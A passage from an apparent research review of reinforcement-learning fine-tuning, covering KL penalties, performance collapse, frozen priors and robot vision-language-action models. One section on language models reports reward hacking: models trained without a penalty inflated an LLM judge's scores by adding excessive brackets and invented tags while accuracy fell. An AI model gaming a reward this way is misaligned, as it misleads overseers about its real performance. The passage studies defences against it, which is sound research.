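| Large maze, chosen goals | 29% → 96% | 11 | 29% → 95% | 20 |
| Kitchen, some complete demonstrations | 70% → 100% | 6 | 73% → 93% | 68 |
| Kitchen, incomplete demonstrations only | 47% → 81% | 3 | 47% → 72% | 42 |
| Hand opens a door | 26% → 100% | 26 | 31% → 80% | 31 |
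| Hand turns a pen | 69% → 100% | 14 | 66% → 97% | 52 |
| Average | 46% → 96% | 12 | 45% → 84% | 37 |

Cal-QL dropped by an average of 35 points and finished with a 69% success rate. CQL dropped by 39 points and finished at 62%. IQL started at only 28%, so it had less room to fall. It dropped by 24 points and finished at 19%.

ANCHOR's advantage in early stability came mostly from the kitchen and pen tasks. On the door task, every method fell to zero at some point. The comparison also somewhat favoured ANCHOR, because the team chose ANCHOR's best settings for each task from 18 combinations but took most of the other methods' settings from existing code. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because ANCHOR still reduced the collapse on three tasks with moderately different penalty strengths and lengths.

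The team compared the fading penalty with a fixed penalty and no penalty on three tasks. Without a penalty, performance collapsed on all three. The fixed penalty reduced the collapse but could limit later improvement, especially in the maze and kitchen tasks, where the starting policy was mediocre. The fading penalty most consistently kept the drop small and the final score high.

A related control replaced the KL penalty with imitation of the old recordings, which ANCHOR did not have access to. On the kitchen task with some complete demonstrations, runs with a strong imitation term reached 57% success when the term's weight stayed fixed and 99% when it faded. On the pen task, the fixed weight led to a smaller drop, 7 points instead of 15, but a lower final success rate, 93% instead of 98%.

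ANCHOR's regret bound explains why the right duration depends on the starting policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\;\le\;T_1\Delta_0+C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t}+\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{after}}(T-T_1).$$

T₁ is the number of rounds under the penalty, Δ₀ is the gap between the best policy and the starting one, δ_t is how far the policy may move in round t, and C is a constant. The last term is the regret after the penalty is removed. If the best policy always succeeds, staying at a starting policy with 30% success gives 70 fewer successes per hundred attempts, compared with 10 fewer for a starting policy with 90% success.

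#### Weak starting policies and hard exploration

The fading penalty helped most when the starting checkpoint had good behaviour to protect. On a pen task and a kitchen task, it clearly reduced the drop in performance for strong checkpoints but helped weak ones much less.

On two other tasks, the starting policies almost never succeeded, so the team set the penalty to zero. One, a kitchen task, was still learnable without it. On the other, where a hand had to move an object to a target, no method made progress. In a still larger ant maze, ANCHOR finished below its starting level even with a penalty that faded over the whole online stage. A fixed penalty combined with full CQL pessimism did not significantly improve the final result. The robot needed to find new routes, which it couldn't do by staying near its old behaviour.

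Adding the fading penalty to IQL reduced the early drop but did not raise final performance. The team also tried a version for *flow policies*, networks that turn random noise into an action and can represent several distinct ways to act. These networks don't give the probability of an action directly, so the team penalised the distance between the old and new actions for the same noise. Final success rose from 25% to 92% in a humanoid maze but stayed at 40% on a puzzle task.

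### When a robot imitates its own recent behaviour

Many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behavior with an imitation loss instead of a KL penalty. If the developer discards the recordings but keeps this loss, the policy starts to imitate the robot's recent behavior. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that this erases what the policy learned offline.

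Their main example, IFQL, has a flow policy that proposes several actions and a critic that picks one to carry out. Suppose 20% of the recorded grips are from above. A policy that imitates the recordings will then almost certainly include at least one such grip among 32 proposals. If the critic at first scores side grips higher, the robot's new data will contain few grips from above, and imitating that data might cut them to 0.1% of proposals. Only about 3% of sets of 32 would then include one, so the critic could rarely choose a grip from above even if it later learned that this grip is best.

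The remedy is to stop the imitation and freeze the flow policy, called the *behavioural prior*, while the critic keeps learning. This improved average results for three algorithms over 35 simulated tasks, with three runs per task. The time at which imitation stopped made a large difference to final success after a million online steps:

| Imitation stops after | Robot arm arranges two cubes | Ant robot plays football |
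|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 85% | 71% |
| 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Varying the weight of the imitation loss between a tenth and ten times its usual value did not prevent the collapse. Starting with 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy kept success above zero, but freezing worked much better. Freezing also helped with low-quality recordings and human demonstrations.

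A frozen prior is useful only if the rest of the system can use what it has learned. In FQL, a second, faster network chooses the actions and learns partly by copying the frozen flow policy. This version reached 98% on the cube task, but 0% without the copying.

Freezing also failed with a Gaussian policy in place of IFQL's flow policy. A Gaussian policy spreads its choices around a single movement, so if the robot passes an obstacle on the left in some recordings and on the right in others, the policy may send it straight into the obstacle. ReBRAC, another method with a simple policy, collapsed with or without the imitation loss.

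The Gaussian policies in ANCHOR's main experiments improved without old data, so simple policies don't always fail, although Islam and colleagues conclude that the prior has to represent several kinds of behaviour. Removing ReBRAC's imitation loss leaves its policy free to follow the critic rather than freezing it, much as in the ANCHOR runs without a penalty, which also collapsed.

### Whether the critic or the policy causes the collapse

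Zhou and colleagues, who developed WSRL, attribute the collapse largely to falling value estimates. Islam and colleagues argue that the policy can fail first. The imitation loss doesn't train the critic, so it can harm the critic only through the data the robot collects. When they continued imitation training, the policy's actions became less varied, and the critic became worse at telling actions in good recordings from actions in bad ones. When they froze the prior and trained the critic only on new data, performance improved, even after they replaced IFQL's cautious critic training with ordinary bootstrapping.

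This is good evidence that continued imitation is itself harmful. Errors in the critic may also have contributed, because the critic selects the actions that IFQL imitates. A more accurate critic would have given the policy better examples.

The evidence from *ANCHOR* is similarly incomplete. Slowing the critic's change did not prevent the collapse, but a critic held near its offline values also keeps its offline mistakes. A KL penalty on the policy can work by limiting the damage from wrong estimates, as in the example with grips A and B. ANCHOR's own theory describes this effect. It assumes that the critic is accurate where the offline policy goes, and shows that the critic's average error grows at most in proportion to √δ when the policy moves by a KL divergence of at most δ.

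The success of a policy-side remedy therefore doesn't show that the policy caused the collapse. It is still unknown whether a policy would collapse if its critic were accurate from the start. Researchers could test this by running the starting policy for a long time without updating it, training the critic on the resulting data until its predictions match the real returns, and only then updating the policy, with no KL penalty. WSRL's warm-up collects such data, but WSRL starts updating the policy without first training the critic to be accurate. Running the same experiment with the original critic, and repeating both with a KL penalty, would separate the effect of critic accuracy from that of the penalty. ANCHOR also lists separating these effects as future work.

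### Learned and checkable rewards in language models

GRPO has no critic, so the errors that can mislead the policy come from the reward. When the reward comes from a learned model, a KL penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers that the reward model can score reliably. The penalty is less useful when the reward comes from an exact check, because there are fewer reward errors to guard against, and it still slows learning.

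*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of reward using a variant of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models. The first four rows give accuracy on school mathematics, and the others give the share of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer.

| Source of reward | Model size (parameters) | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
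|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Automatic check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

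Although the judge had access to the correct answer, models trained without a penalty learned to raise its scores by adding excessive brackets and invented tags, while their accuracy fell. With the automatic check, the penalty helped neither model and hindered the smaller one. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty for the mathematics runs, so a weaker one might have hindered the smaller model less.

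Ma and colleagues cite work in which removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model improved reasoning with checkable rewards, but they call the penalty essential when the reward is learned. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes code for graphics processors. Its developers added the penalty with β = 0.001 to stop nonsensical, repetitive output, but the reward levelled off. Strictly limiting the size of each gradient step worked better.

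Another defence against a flawed reward, besides a KL penalty, is Ackermann and colleagues' method of penalising large gradients. This favours solutions whose reward barely changes when the parameters change slightly. The method beat the KL penalty in all seven settings, reaching 67.8% with the judge on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Even with an exact reward, dropping the penalty completely may reduce variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of reasoning, a policy trained without the penalty ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

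### Fading the penalty or moving the reference

A fixed reference model eventually becomes a poor guide if the policy has improved a lot. One solution is to gradually reduce the penalty, as ANCHOR does. Another is a *reference reset*, which replaces the reference model with the current policy and keeps the penalty at full strength.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. In the two-grip example, training to the optimum with β = 1 multiplies the odds of B by about 1.35. Ten such stages, each followed by a reset, raise B's probability from 10% to 69%, the same as a single stage with β = 0.1. Any advantage of resets over a smaller β must therefore come from the path training takes to the optimum.

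Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain how the route can matter. Policy-gradient training pushes up an answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so a common good answer can crowd out a rare better one. Suppose answer A earns 1 and has a probability of 10%, B earns 0.9 and has 80%, and C earns 0 and has 10%. One large update gives:

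| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.82 |
| After | 7% | 90% | 3% | 0.88 |

The average reward rises while the best answer becomes rarer. This can provably continue until the best answer is exponentially unlikely, even with exact gradients and a starting model that produces it fairly often. Training then stalls because the model almost never samples the answer that should be reinforced.

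A fixed KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve, and a weak penalty constrains the policy strongly only after most of the damage is done. Resets allow a strong penalty at each stage, so the policy improves in small steps and can still reach good answers. The guarantees cover a simplified model with fixed internal features, not the training of a whole network.

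The experiments with resets are mixed. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarise posts, with a larger reward model as the judge:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smallest Pythia model, they also lowered β at each stage to match how much resets weaken the penalty in theory. This worked better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. They attribute the advantage of resets to keeping the policy in regions where the reward model is accurate, unlike Huang and colleagues' theory, which is about rare good answers. On general instructions, where they again used a learned reward model, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. Resets also need many more training steps.

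Some developers reset the reference model only when something goes wrong. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run whose score on held-out programming problems suddenly fell. In other cases, progress stopped and the KL divergence jumped. The developers reset both the reference model and the optimiser's stored statistics, which allowed training to continue. Because they changed both at once, it is unclear which reset helped.

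There is less evidence on fading the penalty. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses a penalty that rises briefly and then decays to zero during online preference training. *KDRL* (2025) reports better results when the penalty weakens gradually, but that penalty keeps the model close to a stronger teacher rather than to its starting point. No published language model experiment seems to repeat ANCHOR's test of whether a fading penalty prevents performance from falling during the first updates.

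Robotics results don't give a simple ranking either. ANCHOR tests an adapted version of PROTO, an earlier method whose reference slowly follows the current policy. In a large maze, the adapted PROTO did about as well as ANCHOR, dropping 7 points and reaching 97% final success. On the pen task, however, it dropped 46 points, compared with 14 for ANCHOR.

### Distance from the start and lost skills

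Developers also use the KL penalty to preserve skills outside the training task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers some support for this, finding that models often forget more the further they move from their starting point.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares SFT with GRPO by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, GRPO forgot much less than SFT, even without a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that GRPO learns from answers the model already writes, which leads it to nearby solutions, whereas SFT can pull it towards distant ones. The distance from the starting model, measured only on the new task's prompts, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

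A small image classifier allowed a more direct test of whether a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point. The classifier first learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different solutions were perfect. Distance from the starting network explained 96% of the forgetting of clothes. SFT on the perfect solution nearest to that network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance matters more than the training method.

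*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. Some models moved further from their starting point than others but forgot less. Distance measured on one task's prompts doesn't capture every change in the model's behavior on other prompts.

Neither result shows that adding a KL penalty would preserve skills. The usual penalty also averages over the current model's answers, whereas both studies average over the starting model's. Suppose a kind of answer falls from 10% to 0.01%. The KL divergence is only 0.10 when averaged over the current model's answers, because they now hardly ever include that kind, but 0.60 when averaged over the starting model's. A developer worried about forgetting can measure the change the second way by saving answers from the starting model and tracking their probability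 during training. A sharp drop is a reason to run the tests of other skills sooner.

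## What reinforcement learning on large robot models shows

Most of the robot results so far come from small networks trained on recordings of a single task. Their drops in performance could come from physical control itself, in which case language models are less at risk, or from narrow training, in which case broad pretraining should protect a large model whether it moves a robot or writes text. *Vision-language-action models* help separate these explanations because they control robots but share much of their design and pretraining with language models.

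### How such a model works

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model starts from Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters that takes in images and text, and adds an "action expert" of 860 million parameters that produces movements. Its input is camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first writes the next subtask in words, then outputs a *chunk*, a short sequence of joint and gripper commands that the robot runs at 50 per second.

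The action expert is a flow policy and learns by *flow matching*. Training mixes a recorded action a with noise ω to get ηa + (1 − η)ω, where η is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict ω − a from the mixture. If the recorded movement is 2 mm and the noise is −1 mm, the mixture at η = 0.5 is 0.5 mm and the correct prediction is −3 mm. To produce a movement, the model starts from noise and subtracts its predictions in small steps, going from −1 mm to 2 mm in this example. PPO and GRPO are awkward to use with these models because they need the probability of each action, which flow policies don't give directly.

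Physical Intelligence pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, along with images and text from the web. Supervised fine-tuning can keep some of this variety. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a mixture of robot demonstrations, navigation and questions about images, in which the text loss has a weight of 0.1 and the action loss a weight of 1. The text loss is meant to preserve the model's ability to understand language and images while it learns to act.

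### How fast direct fine-tuning can fail

The simplest way to improve a pretrained policy online is to keep updating all of its weights, but this can quickly make the policy worse. Policy Decorator (Yuan et al., 2024) showed this in simulation with policies that were large for the time, though not vision-language-action models. One of them, a transformer, could stack a red cube on a green one in about 70% of attempts. Yuan and colleagues then began training it with a randomly initialized critic. After 100 updates, the arm still picked up the red cube but couldn't place it accurately, and after 200 it struggled to pick it up at all.

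An untrained critic scores some actions above others arbitrarily, and each update moves the policy towards the higher-scored actions. The arm received a reward only for a finished stack, so once it stopped succeeding, it received nothing that could correct the critic. Shortening the task helped. In a tap-turning task, fine-tuning reached 100% success instead of zero when the original policy carried out the first 120 steps.

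Training the critic first did not reliably help. Soft actor-critic automatically adjusts its bonus for random behaviour, and this bonus grew out of control during the critic's warm-up. The team then held the bonus constant during the warm-up and let it adjust again afterwards, but three of six runs still became unstable.

In one comparison using a critic trained on demonstrations with Cal-QL, replacing a small policy network with a large one made results worse. Results improved again when the large network started from weights pretrained by imitation.

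### Updating the whole model online

Language model developers would probably start with PPO or GRPO. Robotics researchers have applied both to vision-language-action models, but Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE*, note that this work remains largely in simulation because the methods need so many fresh attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that PPO is often unstable on these large models. Amin and colleagues do cite real robots that used PPO to learn tasks such as moving a bowl. When they tried a version of PPO on folding T-shirts, it stayed stable only with a tight limit on each update, and it barely improved on the starting policy. However, some of the data came from people and older policies, while PPO is meant for data from the current policy. These results provide little evidence about whether GRPO would cause unlearning on a physical robot.

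FORCE uses Cal-QL instead. The team started from two pretrained models, Octo and π0, and trained them in three stages:

1. Train a Cal-QL critic on expert demonstrations of the task. Meanwhile, train the policy to imitate the demonstrations and to favour actions the critic rates highly.
2. Collect a small batch of the robot's own attempts, add it to the demonstrations, and continue training on the mixture.
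3. Train online without Cal-QL's penalty. Take half of each batch from demonstrations and successful attempts, and half from all online attempts. In each state from the online attempts, let the policy propose several actions. If the critic rates them higher on average than the recorded action, imitate the better proposals, and otherwise imitate the recorded action.

When the team left out the second stage, performance fell as soon as online training began. It recovered, but the robot needed an average of 20,000 steps to reach 80% success on four simulated tasks, compared with 13,500 for the full method. So initial unlearning does occur in broadly pretrained policies, and Cal-QL's floor did not prevent it when the critic had learned only from expert demonstrations.

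Average success on six simulated tasks, over three runs, was:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Octo, imitation only | 4% |
| π0, imitation only | 43% |
| CQL | 16% |
| Cal-QL | 45% |
| ConRFT, which combines imitation and Q-learning | 71% |
| FORCE with Octo | 82% |
| FORCE with π0 | 87% |

The paper's text gives Cal-QL a lower score on one task, which would reduce that average to 42%. Cal-QL never succeeded on two of the six tasks.

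On a physical arm, FORCE raised average success from 48% to 98% across six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, without human corrections. The average attempt fell from 115 steps to 39. Each task's success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test attempts per task. FORCE compares training with and without the second stage only in simulation, so that stage's contribution on the real arm is an inference.

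### Using value estimates as labels

Amin and colleagues don't let the policy chase the critic's highest-rated action. Their method, RECAP, uses value estimates to label recorded actions and then trains the policy by imitation. Each round has four steps:

1. Robots attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from the real outcomes to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
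3. Each recorded action receives the label "Advantage: positive" if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if not. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy learns to reproduce every recorded action, with the label as part of its input. On the robot, the input always contains the positive label.

Suppose 20% of recorded grips are from above and 80% are from the side, and 90% of the grips from above and 30% of those from the side are labeled positive. Conditioned on a positive label, the policy grips from above with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. A wrong value estimate can distort this mixture, but it doesn't train the policy to choose movements that are absent from the data. The value function also learns from Monte Carlo returns, which avoids bootstrapping errors.

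Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Each round of cardboard box assembly had 600 attempts by the robots alone and 360 with human help. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. The success rate improved in both rounds, so the initial drop came from the robots working more slowly. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a position where the starting policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%.

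RECAP limits accumulated damage by retraining the policy and value function from the pretrained checkpoint in each round, using all the data gathered so far for the task, instead of continuing from the previous round. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift, but give no figures for the alternative. Working in rounds also lets developers test each new version on the robot before using it to collect more data, as *Physical AI* points out.

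### Small corrections to a frozen model

A third approach leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions. In Policy Decorator, the robot adds the correction to the original action and carries out the result. Yuan and colleagues limited the correction's size to 0.03 for stacking cubes and 0.2 for pushing a chair, where an unrestricted correction could reach 1. At first the robot almost always used the original action alone, then the share of corrected actions rose steadily to 100%. Success rates became nearly perfect on most of the eight tasks.

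The same kind of correction network often failed without the limit and the gradual start. Its early outputs were random, and on a precise task they kept the robot from ever succeeding. Freezing the old weights therefore preserves what the policy has learned, but the correction network can still disrupt the robot's behaviour.

*Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a vision-language-action model on two real tasks. In one, the robot picks up a circuit board, turns it and inserts a chip into a slot with millimetre precision. In the other, two arms pull apart blocks and sort them onto plates of matching colours. The team used 240 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality and more than 3,000 online attempts.

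Their value estimator predicts progress through the task from the current camera images and a short history. An action counts as high quality if progress then rises enough, and the policy learns with these labels much as in RECAP. The team next froze the policy and added an adapter:

$$\text{action} = \text{original action} + g \times r,$$

where r is a correction of limited size and g is a gate between 0 and 1. If the original movement is 4 mm and r is −1 mm, a nearly closed gate of 0.02 gives 3.98 mm and an open gate of 0.95 gives 3.05 mm. The adapter starts with no effect. It learns to match high-quality online actions while leaving the policy's actions on the old recordings alone. Each round mixes online and offline data at three to one and stops after 900 updates, so that the gate doesn't overfit. In use, the gate stayed closed most of the time and opened mainly while the robot aligned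 the board or inserted the chip.

Three rounds of 500 attempts raised the success rate at chip insertion from 46% to 86%. In long uninterrupted tests, the robot inserted 30 of 35 chips and completed 58 of 70 block trials. The chip result is consistent with a true success rate from about 70% to 95%, because it comes from only 35 attempts.

The team also compared several methods after a single round. "Strict" labels mark the top 30% of actions by progress over 20 video frames, while "loose" labels mark the top 50% by progress over 60.

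| Method | Chip insertion | Block sorting |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger: retrain the policy on human corrections | 20% | 66% |
| Adapter, strict labels | 56% | 70% |
| Adapter, loose labels | 32% | 84% |
| Adapter, strict labels, no history | 40% | 70% |

DAgger lowered the success rate on chip insertion from 46% to 20%, so a large pretrained model can lose a skill even when no critic guides its training. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to clumsy human corrections, which DAgger imitates regardless of quality. But DAgger also retrains the policy, while the other methods train only the adapter, so the comparison doesn't show whether those methods avoided the loss because of their labels or because they froze the policy. Xia and colleagues say that fine-tuning the whole policy is unstable, but they don't test this with the same filtered data.

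### Forgetting earlier tasks

These experiments tested only the task being trained, not skills learned earlier. In 2026, two groups trained large vision-language-action models on one task after another, and Ma and colleagues report that both found little forgetting. One of the groups, Hu, Shim and colleagues, used a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Removing any one of the three caused a collapse.

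This is the most direct evidence here that large-scale pretraining protects old skills but isn't enough by itself. It fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that language models forget less when they learn from their own answers. Ma and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning a whole policy succeeded in simulation but collapsed on real robots, so the simulated results above may be too encouraging.

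### Physical control or narrow training

The table sets out what each policy and its value estimates had learned from before the online stage.

| Experiment | Policy | Value estimates | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Decorator, direct fine-tuning | Demonstrations of one task | None, random weights | Severe within 200 updates |
| FORCE without the second stage | Many tasks, then one | Demonstrations of one task | Immediate, then recovery |
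| FORCE, full method | Many tasks, then one | The same, plus the robot's own attempts | None reported |
| RECAP | Many tasks, then one | Outcomes of many tasks, then one | Speed only, in one task |
| Robo-ValueRL, adapter | Mixed-quality robot data | Progress in many tasks | None reported |

FORCE's policies had broad pretraining and their success rates still fell, so narrow policy training can't be the whole explanation. FORCE's critic, however, had been trained only on demonstrations of one task. RECAP's value function had much broader training and learned from real outcomes, and RECAP's success rates did not fall. The breadth of the critic's training may therefore matter more than the breadth of the policy's, although the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

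Collapse can also happen without physical control. In the VC-PPO experiments, a 32-billion-parameter language model lost much of its accuracy because its value model was poorly initialized. A cleaner test would pair the same robot policy with each of two equal-sized critics, one trained on many tasks and the other on a single task, and compare the first few thousand online steps.

### What remains specific to robots

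Small errors are more serious in physical control than in text generation. One Policy Decorator task was to insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance, so an update that shifted every movement by 4 mm would make the peg miss every time. A language model would still usually write the right digit after an update lowered that digit's probability from 95% to 90%. In Robo-ValueRL's chip task, a stretch of about ten video frames could decide whether the insertion succeeded. This sensitivity to small errors may be why a few hundred updates can ruin a robot policy that was nearly right.

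A robot also has to act on time. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 16 commands would cover about a third of a second. FORCE and Robo-ValueRL both use action networks that produce a movement in one step, partly to meet such time limits. By contrast, a language model can spend a minute on a mathematics problem, because the problem doesn't change while the model works.

Unlike a language model writing a single answer, a robot may also lack important information about its situation, because an arm can block the cameras' view and two stages of a task can look alike. Before the online stage, the policy produced using Robo-ValueRL's estimator inserted 46% of chips when the estimator had a history of earlier images and 28% when it didn't.

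Robot attempts are slow: the time limit for assembling a box was ten minutes, so one round of 960 attempts could take up to 160 hours of robot time. People also had to judge the results, step in and put things back in place, and Amin and colleagues list this labour as a limitation. Bad attempts can spill coffee or damage equipment, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unreliable value estimates can cause dangerous, erratic movements. Practice in a learned model of the world would be cheaper, but a policy may exploit the model's mistakes, so *Physical AI* advises against using the model in place of physical tests.

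### What these models cannot show about text

The real-robot experiments with RECAP and Robo-ValueRL ran for two or three rounds of several hundred attempts. Language model training can involve thousands of updates, each with hundreds of new answers. A slow loss of variety or a gradual drift towards exploiting flaws in the reward might not appear in such short runs. Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint after each round would also hide some of the drift.

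RECAP's main results also come from a separate specialist model for each task. Forgetting how to make coffee doesn't lower a robot's score on the laundry test, whereas a language model normally has to keep its other skills. The sequential experiments that Ma and colleagues cite are closer to that situation, but they still involve robot tasks.

The limited correction has no exact counterpart in text, because a movement can change by 3% and stay nearly the same, while a language model has to choose between discrete tokens such as "yes" and "no". A developer can freeze a language model and train a small network to adjust its token probabilities, but even a slight adjustment can change a word early in an answer and lead to a different conclusion. Robo-ValueRL's success with its adapter therefore doesn't show how large such an adjustment could safely be.
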